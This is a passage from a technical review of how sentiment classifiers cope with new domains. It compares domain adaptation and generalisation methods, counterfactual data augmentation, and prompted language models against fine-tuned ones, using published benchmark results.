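Here ε_S and ε_T are the errors in the two domains, d(Y_S, Y_T) is the distance between their label shares, and d(Z_S, Z_T) is the distance between their features. Both distances are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the result applies when the labels are at least as far apart as the features. For music and software with perfectly matched features, it guarantees a combined error of at least about 5 points, much less than the 29 from direct counting. More generally, when label shares differ, bringing the features closer together raises the minimum combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching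 and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls methods that learn matching features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" in such cases.

This problem cannot show up on the four-domain benchmark, because half of the labelled reviews in every domain are positive. The distance between the label shares is therefore zero, and so is the bound. A method can do well on the benchmark and still fail in a shop whose products differ in popularity.

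It is less clear how much this harms review classifiers in practice. Zhao and colleagues experimented on images of handwritten and photographed digits, using collections in which the share of each digit differs. Under domain-adversarial training, accuracy on the target rose quickly at first and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the theory, though other causes could produce a similar curve. With a small α, the features match only roughly, so the forced errors may be small. Repeating Ganin and colleagues' experiment on Amazon reviews, with the reviews' natural class shares, would test the harm directly.

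*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that learned features may predict labels better in the source than in the target, and that this error cannot be observed without target labels. For example, a classifier trained on book reviews might be adapted to reviews of kitchen appliances. The word "leaking" is a strong sign that a review is about an appliance, so dropping it makes the domains harder to tell apart. Dropping it also does not reduce accuracy on the labelled book reviews, where it hardly occurs. Training may therefore discard the word, although it is one of the most useful for classifying sentiment in the target.

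Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptation should also align the label shares. For example, a developer could estimate the share of positive target reviews with Lipton and colleagues' method, then reweight the source reviews to match. But new vocabulary makes that estimate unreliable, and the developer would have to adapt the classifier first to get a better one, which isn't safe without a good estimate.

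### Unlabelled reviews by new reviewers

Sagawa and colleagues ran the largest test on reviews. They added unlabelled text to the WILDS benchmark, and their Amazon experiments used 268,761 further unlabelled reviews by 1,334 of the new reviewers on whom they tested the classifier. Every method could therefore learn from other reviews by the people whose ratings it had to predict.

The table shows accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Ordinary training uses only the labelled source reviews. The penalty on feature statistics is a simpler way to match domains. It applies to differences in the features' averages and in how the features vary together.

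| Method | Accuracy at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2 |
| Continued pretraining on target reviews | 53.9 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 53.3 |
| Penalty on feature statistics | 53.3 |
| Self-labelling | 52.3 |
| Ordinary training with the true labels of the added reviews | 56.4 |

None of the four adaptation methods beat ordinary training, but most of the differences are small. With 75 test reviews per person, a difference of 0.9 points is less than one review, and repeated runs of ordinary training varied by about as much. Sagawa and colleagues describe the methods as performing similarly to ordinary training. The results are good evidence that adaptation did not help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

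Even with the true rating of every added review, accuracy rose by only 2.2 points (last row), so the reviews could not have helped much without labels. Some of the difficulty probably comes from personal rating habits, and a method that learns which words occur together cannot detect that a certain customer never gives five stars.

Sagawa and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of continued pretraining. The general text used to pretrain the model may already resemble product reviews more than it resembles biomedical papers, which leaves less to learn. Their test also measures accuracy on the reviewers whose text is classified least accurately, within one kind of text, whereas earlier studies moved models to new kinds of text. Both explanations are plausible, and they make the Amazon results weak evidence about a move from books to kitchen appliances, where words missing from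 the training data matter more. Results were similar on the online comments in CivilComments, where neither self-labelling nor continued pretraining brought a clear gain.

Adaptation succeeded on two of the eight datasets in the study, both image collections. On microscope images from a new hospital, one method raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4%. The successful methods depended on altering images without changing their meaning, for example by cropping them or shifting their colours. Reviews are harder to alter this way because removing or replacing one word can reverse the sentiment.

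### Choosing a method without target labels

Adaptation methods have more settings than ordinary training, such as the number of pivots, the share of words to delete or the weight α. The best values depend on the target, but in real use there are no labelled target reviews for choosing them. Glorot and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy within the training domains, which may not be the ones that transfer best. Ganin and colleagues used reverse classification, which trains a new classifier on the labels the adapted classifier gives to target reviews, then tests it on labelled source reviews. An adapted classifier that swapped positive and negative in the target could still score well on this test, because the new classifier could swap them back on the source.

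Sagawa and colleagues chose settings using labelled reviews from a separate group of new reviewers. This is the safest of the three procedures because it tests the settings on a real change of reviewers. The methods still failed to beat ordinary training. The procedure also requires labels from outside the source, which a developer with a single labelled domain does not have.

A small labelled sample from the target can settle whether adaptation has helped, as long as the effect is large. The developer applies both classifiers to the same reviews and only has to consider those on which they disagree. Ziser and Reichart's best model and the autoencoder disagreed on 17% of test reviews, and their accuracies differed by 2.2 points. If D is the share of disagreements and m the difference in accuracy, the sample needed for a margin of error as small as that difference is

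n = 1.96² × (D − m²) / m²,

or about 1,400 reviews. To detect a loss like the autoencoder's on tweets, assuming a difference of 9 points in accuracy and disagreement on 25% of texts, a developer would need only about 115. A check of that size costs an hour of someone's time and would prevent the worst outcome, which is to replace a working classifier with an adapted one that does worse.

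## Which training methods help when the new domain is unknown?

Domain adaptation needs text from the new domain. A company that sells a ready-made sentiment classifier has none, because it doesn't know which shops or hospitals will buy the product. It can only choose training data and a training method that are likely to work well on unfamiliar text, which is the problem of domain generalisation. For review classifiers, training on reviews of several kinds of product instead of one has been the most dependable method so far. Training on reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their sentiment also helped in small experiments. Penalties intended to make a classifier ignore differences between domains have mostly failed to beat ordinary training.

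### Varied training data

Koh and colleagues trained one BERT model to predict star ratings using only book reviews, and another using the same number of reviews from a mixture of books, films and television, home and kitchen products, and electronics. The mixed model was more accurate on 20 of the 23 categories that neither had seen, and its average advantage over all 23 was 1.5 points. Its largest advantage was 4.2 points, on patio and garden products. The exceptions were groceries, magazine subscriptions and the Kindle Store. Book reviews were probably already a good match for the last two, since both sell things to read.

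The amount of data can't explain this advantage, but variety could have helped in two ways. A classifier gives less weight to a word that predicts praise only in book reviews when it also trains on three other categories. Alternatively, one of the added categories may resemble the target, as home and kitchen products resemble garden products. If the second explanation is right, the mixture would help little with a target that resembles none of its categories.

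Somani, Babare and colleagues tried the same approach in Marathi, an Indian language with few labelled texts (*Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis*, 2026). They fine-tuned a Marathi version of BERT on every combination of one, two or three of four domains, and tested each model on the domains left out. Each text is labelled positive, negative or neutral. The table shows average accuracy on the left-out domains, calculated from the published results.

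| Unseen domain | One training domain | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.8 | 72.6 | 73.5 |
| Political tweets | 73.0 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| General tweets | 69.7 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Subtitles | 63.4 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| Average | 68.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |

A second domain added 6 points and a third added nothing on average. Each domain also brought about 15,000 more texts, so some of the 6-point gain may come from having more data. One of the scores behind the table looks wrong. The model trained on film reviews and general tweets scored 78.9% on subtitles, which it had never seen, but only 75.9% on general tweets, which were in its training data. If someone swapped those two figures by mistake, the corrected two-domain average for subtitles would be 73.2%, and the third domain would make no difference there.

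Somani and colleagues conclude that having complementary training domains matters more than having many. Their results for political tweets fit this conclusion. A model trained on film reviews and subtitles classified 77.7% of these tweets correctly, and adding general tweets to its training data lowered its accuracy to 75.7%.

### CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO

Ordinary training pools all reviews and minimises the average error. Several methods also use each training review's domain. Suppose a company trains a classifier on electronics and film reviews, and "Sony" occurs equally often in both. Among reviews that mention Sony, 80% are positive in electronics but only 40% in film. In the pooled data, 60% are positive, so ordinary training gives the word a weight of about log(0.6/0.4) = +0.4.

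Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best weights are the same in every training domain. The best weight for "Sony" would be +1.4 for electronics and −0.4 for films, so the method pushes the model to ignore it. If 90% of the reviews that contain "excellent" are positive in both domains, the best weight for that word is +2.2 in each, and the model can keep it. In practice, the method adds a penalty that grows with how much each domain's error would change if the model's outputs were rescaled for that domain alone.

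A relationship that held in several known domains seems more likely to hold in the next one. But words that express real opinions can also need different weights in different domains. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* gives the example of "boring", which is a real complaint about a book or a kitchen appliance but may count more heavily against the book. The penalty applies to both "boring" and spurious cues such as "Sony".

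CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares features without looking at labels. For two domains it adds the penalty

λ (‖m₁ − m₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average feature values in each domain, C₁ and C₂ describe how the features vary together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the penalty on feature statistics that failed to help with unlabelled target reviews, applied here between the training domains. It discourages any feature that is more common in one domain, including useful ones such as "leaking".

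Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error on the worst training domain. Suppose one classifier mislabels 4% of electronics reviews and 16% of film reviews, and another mislabels 11% of each. The first is better under ordinary training because its average error is 10%, but the second is better under group DRO because its worst error is 11% instead of 16%.

Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on Amazon reviews, treating each reviewer as a domain. The table shows each method's accuracy on unseen reviews by reviewers in the training data and by new reviewers.

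| Method | Familiar reviewers, average | Familiar, 10th percentile | New reviewers, average | New, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7 | 57.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CORAL | 73.4 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 52.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 72.9 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 52.4 |
| Group DRO | 72.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

None of the methods helped. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points, which is at most about one review in 75, so the drop may be chance. Average accuracy on new reviewers fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points, which is more than it varied between repeated runs.

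The table also shows why the gap between familiar and new text is a poor measure of success. With CORAL, the 10th percentile fell by only 2.2 points from familiar to new reviewers, compared with 3.5 for ordinary training. But CORAL scored lower than ordinary training on both groups, and its gap was smaller only because it trailed by more on familiar reviewers.

Koh and colleagues point out that some of these methods are meant for other problems. Group DRO, for example, suits a group that is rare in the training data but matters in use. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The new Amazon reviewers, by contrast, do not appear in the training data at all. Focusing on the hardest training reviewers may even be counterproductive if their star ratings bear little relation to what they write.

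### Reviews rewritten to reverse the label

Another approach changes the data instead of the training objective. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers rewrite IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They turned "fantastic" into "supposed to be fantastic", put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. After checking the results by hand, Kaushik and colleagues had 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training and 488 for testing.

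The method removes spurious cues without anyone listing them. Suppose "horror" occurs in 30 negative and 10 positive reviews, so a simple classifier gives it a weight of log(10/30) = −1.1. The editors leave the word alone because it names a genre. Each negative review therefore gets a positive version that still contains "horror", and each positive review gets a negative version that does too. The word now occurs in 40 reviews with each label, so its weight is zero.

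The table shows accuracy on original and revised test reviews for a linear word-count classifier and for BERT. The last row is a control for the number of training reviews.

| Training reviews | Word counts, original | Word counts, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
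| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word-count classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on revised reviews. BERT's accuracy fell far less, perhaps because its pretraining text included many cases in which the same cues appeared with the opposite sentiment. Classifiers trained on both originals and revisions did well on both, though they scored 1 to 2 points lower on the originals than classifiers trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

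A model could score well on revised reviews just by learning the editors' habits. Testing on other domains is more informative, and the next table compares the last two training sets on that test. The Amazon reviews cover six product categories.

| Target | Word counts: original → both | BiLSTM: original → both | BERT: original → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 → 77.1 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
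| Tweets | 61.2 → 66.5 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 → 87.6 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Revised reviews improved every result in this table, and 14 of the 15 in the full experiment, which included two more models. BERT gained 4 to 5 points, more than any method in the WILDS comparison. The experiment compared training sets of equal size, but each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, whereas star ratings provide labelled reviews for free. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on 19,000 original reviews, which raised BERT's accuracy on original test reviews to 93.2%, but they did not report how those models performed on Amazon, Yelp or Twitter, so it is unclear whether a developer with plenty of rated reviews would benefit from paying for revisions.

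### Why the revisions work, and when they might not

A later paper by some of the same researchers, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explains the gains with a small linear model. A hidden factor z, such as a film's budget, influences both a causal feature x₁, the opinion expressed, and a non-causal feature x₂, such as genre. The label y depends only on x₁:

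x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise, y = x₁ + noise.

If a classifier measures x₁ exactly, linear regression gives it a weight of 1 and gives x₂ a weight of 0. If it measures x₁ with an error of variance v, and every other source of variation has a variance of 1, the weights become

3 / (3 + 2v) for x₁ and v / (3 + 2v) for x₂.

With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2. The model now uses genre because genre carries some information about the opinion, which the model does not capture accurately. Review text contains no measurement error as such, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents opinions imperfectly, which has a similar effect. Revised reviews break the link between y and x₂ because each genre then occurs equally often with each label.

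They tested the explanation by replacing words at random. When they did this to the passages that editors had changed, the accuracy of a word-count classifier trained on IMDb reviews fell by about 11% on IMDb and 29% on Yelp. When they did it to the rest of the text, accuracy fell by 10% on IMDb but rose by 1.5% on Yelp. So the text that editors left unchanged helped with film reviews and slightly hurt with reviews of restaurants and other businesses, as one would expect if it contained mostly spurious cues.

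Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, start from a similar linear model but reach a less favourable conclusion. The revisions remove the link between the label and everything that editors leave unchanged, even when that link is not spurious. If editors reverse reviews only by replacing adjectives, a complaint such as "I walked out after ten minutes" appears under both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it.

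Joshi and He prove that such incomplete edits can be worse than none. In their model, the genuine features together are as informative as the spurious ones. Training with revisions then does more harm than good if the edited features make up less than about 77% of the genuine signal, measured by the squared distance between the class averages. The figure depends on the model's simplified assumptions, but it suggests that editors would have to change most of what expresses the opinion.

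Researchers tested training on edited examples in two tasks other than sentiment classification, answering yes-or-no questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the second task, they sorted edits by type and fine-tuned each RoBERTa model on 1,400 examples. A model trained on edits that only insert words was right on 79.3% of new examples of that type. It scored 67.8% on edits that replace a few words, compared with 75.2% for a model trained on unedited examples, and 55.0% on edits that change a negation, compared with 69.3%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that edited sentence pairs had no advantage over a similar number of unedited ones.

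These results are weaker evidence about reviews. A sentence pair often needs only one edit, but a review may contain a dozen expressions of opinion, and an editor has to change most of them to make the new label fit. Scrambling the unedited passages did not lower accuracy on Yelp, which suggests that editors left little genuine opinion unchanged. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average, so a large set of revisions probably covers many ways of expressing an opinion. The criticism still applies when editors or a program make the same few substitutions everywhere to save money.

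Automatic revision has had mixed results so far. In the scrambling study, BERT trained on human revisions was 4.9 to 21.5 percentage points more accurate on Amazon reviews than BERT trained on reviews that automatic style-transfer methods had converted. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write freer revisions, which resemble the original but may change much more of it. In some settings, training with these revisions worked better than training with human ones. This fits Joshi and He's argument, because freer rewriting changes more of the features that express an opinion.

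### Counterfactual invariance and the source of the labels

If nobody can afford to rewrite reviews, a penalty might achieve the same effect. *Counterfactual invariance*, an idea from Veitch and colleagues (2021), states the aim precisely. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute such as genre if its prediction would stay the same had only the genre been different:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all genres z and z′,

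where X(z) is the review as its author would have written it about a film of genre z. Nobody can observe both versions of an ordinary review, so a training method has to enforce some consequence of invariance that shows up in the available data. Which consequence is the right one depends on whether the label influenced the text or the text influenced the label.

With star ratings, the reviewer's opinion comes first and influences the text. If horror films get fewer positive reviews than romances, a penalty requiring equal shares of positive predictions for both genres would force errors, as in the earlier example of music and software reviews. The appropriate penalty compares predictions within each class, so that positive horror reviews receive the same predictions as positive romance reviews, and likewise for negative ones.

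When readers label a finished text, the text influences the label. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) uses the example of predicting whether a product review is helpful, which should depend on its content and not on whether the reviewer liked the product. Suppose half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones are informative, and readers mark every informative review as helpful. They also mark 40% of the uninformative favourable reviews as helpful, but none of the uninformative unfavourable ones, because popular products attract both favourable reviews and generous readers.

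A classifier that relies only on content predicts "helpful" for half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, so it passes a test for equal shares. Among helpful reviews, however, its predictions differ between the two groups, because 71% of the favourable ones are informative (0.5 out of 0.7) and 100% of the unfavourable ones are. The within-class penalty that suits star ratings would therefore push this classifier to take the reviewer's attitude into account.

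A developer therefore has to know how the labels arose before choosing a penalty. CORAL compares whole domains, so it is a doubtful choice for star ratings when the share of positive reviews differs between domains. Rewriting reviews has a similar difficulty, because the correct revision depends on the author. The product-review example includes sarcastic reviewers, who use a positive tone to express a negative opinion. To write what the same reviewer would have said with the opposite attitude, an editor must first guess whether the original was sincere.

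### Attribution-guided masking

A method from 2026 tries to find misleading words automatically during training. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, estimate how much each word influences RoBERTa's error, flag the most influential quarter of each text, and penalise that influence. The training objective is

L = L_sentiment + λ₁ L_mask + λ₂ L_contrast.

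L_sentiment is the ordinary classification loss. L_mask is the average of aᵢ² over the flagged words, where aᵢ is the estimated influence of word i. This estimate is the word's internal representation multiplied by the gradient of the loss. L_contrast is an optional term for which the flagged words are replaced with alternatives suggested by a language model. It penalises differences between the representations of the original and altered texts.

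Harkare and colleagues call the flagged words potentially spurious, but their rule doesn't test whether they are. "Excellent" is likely to be among the most influential words in a favourable review, and the penalty applies to it just as it does to a user name or a hashtag. The method may work simply by spreading the model's reliance over more words.

Harkare and colleagues trained on three of four domains (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested on the fourth. Their main measure is the absolute difference between source and target F1. For tweets, the most difficult target, the difference was 0.244 with masking, 0.238 with invariant risk minimisation, 0.247 with Fish (a method that favours changes to the model that help in all training domains), 0.248 with group DRO and 0.264 with domain-adversarial training. The 95% interval for masking (0.235 to 0.256) lies within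 the interval for invariant risk minimisation (0.218 to 0.266), and they acknowledge that the best methods are statistically indistinguishable.

The gap is also misleading on Amazon reviews, where every method scored higher on the target than on the source. The gap ignores the direction of the difference, so these gains count against a method. Group DRO had one of the two best target scores on Amazon (94.4) but the second-worst gap. The next table therefore shows the F1 on each target, multiplied by 100, and includes RoBERTa with ordinary training on a single source domain.

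| Target | One source, average | One source, best | Rival methods, three sources | Masking, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82.6 | 90.9 | 88.1–90.6 | 90.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 90.0 | 93.8 | 93.6–94.4 | 93.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 87.2 | 90.5 | 89.2–90.9 | 88.1 |
| Tweets | 68.1 | 71.0 | 68.8–70.7 | 70.6 |

Masking looks much better than ordinary training in the published comparison, but each ordinary model was trained on 10,000 texts from one domain, while the masked model was trained on 30,000 texts from three. Much of the improvement may come from the more varied data. Separating the two effects would require an ordinary model trained on all three sources, which the experiment didn't include. The best single-source model beat masking on every target, though a developer wouldn't know in advance which source to choose. Amazon reviews were the best source for all three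 other targets, perhaps because they cover many kinds of product.

Comparisons between versions of the method are more informative because all versions share the same training data. On tweets, the gap grew from 0.244 to 0.260 without the masking loss and to 0.261 when the program flagged words at random. These increases are only 1.4 and 1.9 times their standard errors over eight runs, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. On the three review domains, both altered versions did about as well as the full method.

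Harkare and colleagues had originally hoped to predict which transfers would fail. Their attribution drift score is

1 − cos(ā_S, ā_T),

where ā_S and ā_T list the average influence of each word in the source and target. The score is 0 if the model relies on the same words in the same proportions in both domains. Over twelve transfers, three versions of it had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the gap. Restricting the score to words that occur in both domains left mostly general sentiment words such as "great", whose influence hardly changes. In another version, almost every transfer had a high score, so the score could not separate good transfers from bad ones. Twelve transfers are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer could not have used any of these scores to foresee a loss.

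### Using other reviews by the same person

All these methods are meant to produce one classifier that suits every domain, but no such classifier exists when reviewers have different rating habits. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) call this posterior drift, a form of concept shift in which the best prediction for the same text varies between domains. They propose giving the model information about the domain along with the text.

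Suppose that half of all reviewers are lenient and half are strict. When lenient reviewers write "decent, does the job", they give four stars 80% of the time and three stars 20% of the time. Strict reviewers do the reverse. A classifier given only the text is right half of the time, whether it predicts three stars or four. If it is also given the type of reviewer, it can be right 80% of the time.

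Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, this advantage is at least γε/2. Here γ is the smallest difference in probability between the best and second-best predictions, given the extra information, and ε is how often that information changes the best prediction between two randomly chosen domains. In the example, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 15 percentage points. The actual gain is 30.

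CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO can't obtain the gain that comes from giving a classifier information about the reviewer. They use reviewers' identities during training, but the finished classifier receives only the text, so it must give "decent, does the job" the same rating no matter who wrote it. Its accuracy can't exceed that of the best text-only classifier, which is already the goal of ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation also discourages features whose meaning varies between reviewers, although those features become useful when the model has information about the reviewer. If one classifier is best for every domain, this information brings no gain in principle, though it can still help a model that is too simple to learn that classifier.

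The largest gain came on sentences that several people had rated on a five-point scale, often differently. BERT predicted 49.1% of individual ratings correctly when it was given only the sentence, and 90.5% when it was also given a profile of the rater. Demographic differences alone seem unlikely to explain this gain. The profile lists twelve attributes, including age, income, politics and home region, which together may identify a single person. If some of the same people also rated the training sentences, the model could have learned their individual rating habits, and the gain would not carry over to new raters.

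The gain was much smaller on the Amazon reviewers from WILDS, where the people in the test were new. Zhu and colleagues gave a model that accepts longer texts than BERT the review to be rated and 20 other reviews by the same person, without their stars. Compared with the same model given only the review, average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%, or one more correct review in 75. The rise in average accuracy is less than twice its standard error over three runs. However, average accuracy also rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all four comparisons that used simple classifiers on frozen encoders, so a small real benefit is likely.

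The small benefit makes sense, because unrated reviews show how people write but not how they award stars. A shop usually has its returning customers' past ratings, and a model trained on those ratings together with the review texts could learn how each customer awards stars. That would require labels from the target, so it would no longer be domain generalisation, and it would not help with a customer's first review.

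## Do pretrained and large language models remove the problem?

Pretraining has made review classifiers much more robust, while special training penalties have helped little. Prompting reduces the problem further, because a prompted model needs few or no labelled reviews from a source domain and so depends less on that domain's wording. In one comparison, GPT-4 lost half a point of F1 when its examples came from a different domain, while a fine-tuned model lost almost four points. But some domains are harder than others for every model. A model also can't learn how a shop separates neutral reviews from mildly favourable ones without some of that shop's labels.

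### Pretrained transformers in 2020

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa with word-count models and with networks built on word vectors. For sentiment, it trained classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another, switching between Amazon product categories, between Yelp reviews of restaurants with different cuisines, and between long IMDb reviews and the short film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The transformers lost much less accuracy than the older models.

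Pretrained word vectors can supply vocabulary missing from the source reviews, but they give a word such as "lightweight" the same vector in every sentence. The transformers take context into account, which is likely one reason they perform better.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger transformers were not necessarily more robust, and that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could reduce robustness. Calderon and colleagues later found that larger fine-tuned models were more accurate both within and across domains, and that their accuracy usually fell less between the two, especially in classification. For sentiment, the average drop was 3.5 points across all their fine-tuned models and 2.1 for DeBERTa-large, the largest. Both findings can be true, since larger models may usually be more robust without always being so, but the 2020 result is no longer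 a good reason to expect no benefit from a larger model.

### Four examples instead of ten thousand

Calderon and colleagues also tested nine prompted language models, all from 2023 or earlier. Each prompt contained an instruction and four labelled reviews, which came either from the same domain as the review to be classified or from a different one. Because of the cost, they used only three of the six domains and 600 test examples. The table compares the F1 scores of the seven models in their main comparison with those of DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 10,000 reviews and tested on the same examples.

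| Model | Within a domain | Across domains | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94.1 | 93.9 | 0.2 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 92.9 | −0.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| NeuralChat 7B | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.3 |
| Orca 2 13B | 92.6 | 92.3 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
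| Mistral 7B | 83.8 | 80.9 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| Orca 2 7B | 80.9 | 79.2 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

The fine-tuned model has the highest score within a domain, though its lead over GPT-4 is only about two reviews in 600. Across domains, five of the seven prompted models in the table beat it. In Calderon and colleagues' sentiment results, Llama 2 70B, NeuralChat and Orca 2 13B all score higher than the fine-tuned model across domains. This contradicts their statement that fine-tuned models outperform every model outside the GPT family in both settings, although the statement holds for most of their tasks.

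GPT-4 and DeBERTa differ more in their worst cases than in their averages. GPT-4's worst source drop, 11.0 points, is slightly larger than DeBERTa's. But its target drop never exceeds 2.0 points, so at least 9 of those 11 points must come from a harder target domain, and examples from that domain would have recovered at most 2.0 points. In one transfer, DeBERTa scored 10.2 points lower than it would have if trained on the target domain.

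The same pattern holds for the prompted models as a group. Differences in difficulty between domains account for 94% of the variation in their source drops, compared with 34% for fine-tuned sentiment models. Differences in word frequency correlate with the target drop at 0.73 for fine-tuned models but only 0.12 for prompted ones. A large fall in a prompted model's score therefore usually means that the new reviews are hard to classify, and better examples are unlikely to fix it.

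### Why a few examples do less harm

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a few examples in a prompt tie a model less closely to the source domain than fine-tuning does. The examples leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them to reduce error on source reviews and does nothing to preserve what the model learned from other text.

Word counts give a simplified picture of the difference. Suppose a model's general knowledge of "compact" is worth 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable occurrences, which gives the word a weight of zero. Fine-tuning on electronics reviews adds 60 favourable and 20 unfavourable occurrences, and the weight rises to log(110/70), or 0.45. Four examples in a prompt might add a single favourable occurrence, and the weight rises to log(51/50), or 0.02. A film reviewer who calls a thriller "compact" would mislead the first model more than the second.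 (All these counts are invented, and a real network doesn't keep such a tally.)

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Adding more examples to the prompt usually raised scores both within and across domains, but in some cases it also slightly widened the gap between them, as stronger anchoring would. But the comparison between DeBERTa and GPT-4 can't establish the cause because GPT-4 also had far more pretraining. A cleaner test would compare fine-tuning and prompting on the same model.

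The table also shows that training to follow instructions matters. NeuralChat, a version of Mistral 7B further trained on instructions and answers, has the same number of parameters but scored 11.5 points higher across domains. It lost nothing on average, whereas Mistral lost 2.9 points. Perhaps a model that can follow the instruction can do the task without relying on the examples.

Anchoring on examples is harmful only when they come from outside the target domain. Four reviews from the target domain can show a model how labels are used there, which may explain why Claude Haiku caught up with trained classifiers on star ratings once Vega Barajas gave it examples.

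### BOSS and the choice of hard test sets

Average losses of a few points depend on which domains researchers choose. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier tests were too easy and built a benchmark called BOSS from clearly different and challenging datasets. Its sentiment task trains classifiers on Amazon reviews and tests them on DynaSent, SemEval tweets and SST. Across the benchmark's five tasks, fine-tuned models with enough training data did better on text like that data, while large language models with examples in the prompt did better on the shifted datasets. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' results for sentiment.

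Calderon and colleagues object that studies of deliberately hard datasets overestimate how badly models cope with ordinary changes of domain. DynaSent is a good example of such a dataset. To build it, Potts and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on Amazon, Yelp and other reviews to search millions of Yelp reviews for difficult sentences. Half of the sample were sentences that the model labelled positive although they came from one-star reviews, or negative although they came from five-star reviews. Crowd workers then supplied the true labels, and Potts and colleagues assembled test sets on which the model scored no better than chance.

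Selection alone can produce such a score. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 sentences correctly. On a test set drawn from those 1,000 sentences, with all 100 mistakes and only 50 of the correctly labeled sentences, the same classifier has an accuracy of 33%, which is chance level for three classes.

In a second round, workers wrote or edited sentences to fool an improved version of the model. The original model had a macro-F1 of 76.6 on Amazon reviews and 56.8 on these sentences. This source drop of almost 20 points is several times the average in Calderon and colleagues' study, partly because workers wrote the sentences to be difficult and because each example is a single sentence. The labels also contribute, because DynaSent reserves "neutral" for sentences without any sentiment, while the training data used it for three-star reviews.

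The way DynaSent's sentences were selected may also bias the comparison between fine-tuned and prompted models. Either a classifier fine-tuned on reviews got them wrong, or people wrote them to fool such a classifier. Other classifiers fine-tuned on reviews probably share many of its mistakes, while a prompted model may make different ones, so some of the prompted models' advantage on DynaSent could come from the selection. Hard sets are still useful for finding weaknesses. A company whose customers are often sarcastic may learn more from DynaSent than from kitchen reviews, but a shop that adds a new product line should not expect to lose 20 points.

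### Turkish shop reviews and the neutral class

More recent comparisons mostly test whether fine-tuning is still worthwhile when training and test data come from the same collection. For *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) collected 6,381 reviews from Turkish shopping sites, which two annotators labelled negative, neutral or positive. They fine-tuned BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, on 80% of the reviews and compared it on the remaining 1,274 with six open-weight language models, which received an instruction but no examples. The table shows results, in percentages, for BERTurk, logistic regression on word counts, and the best and worst of the language models that always gave a valid answer.

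| Model | Accuracy | Neutral reviews recognised | Accuracy on positive and negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 83.7 | 60.8 | 90.4 |
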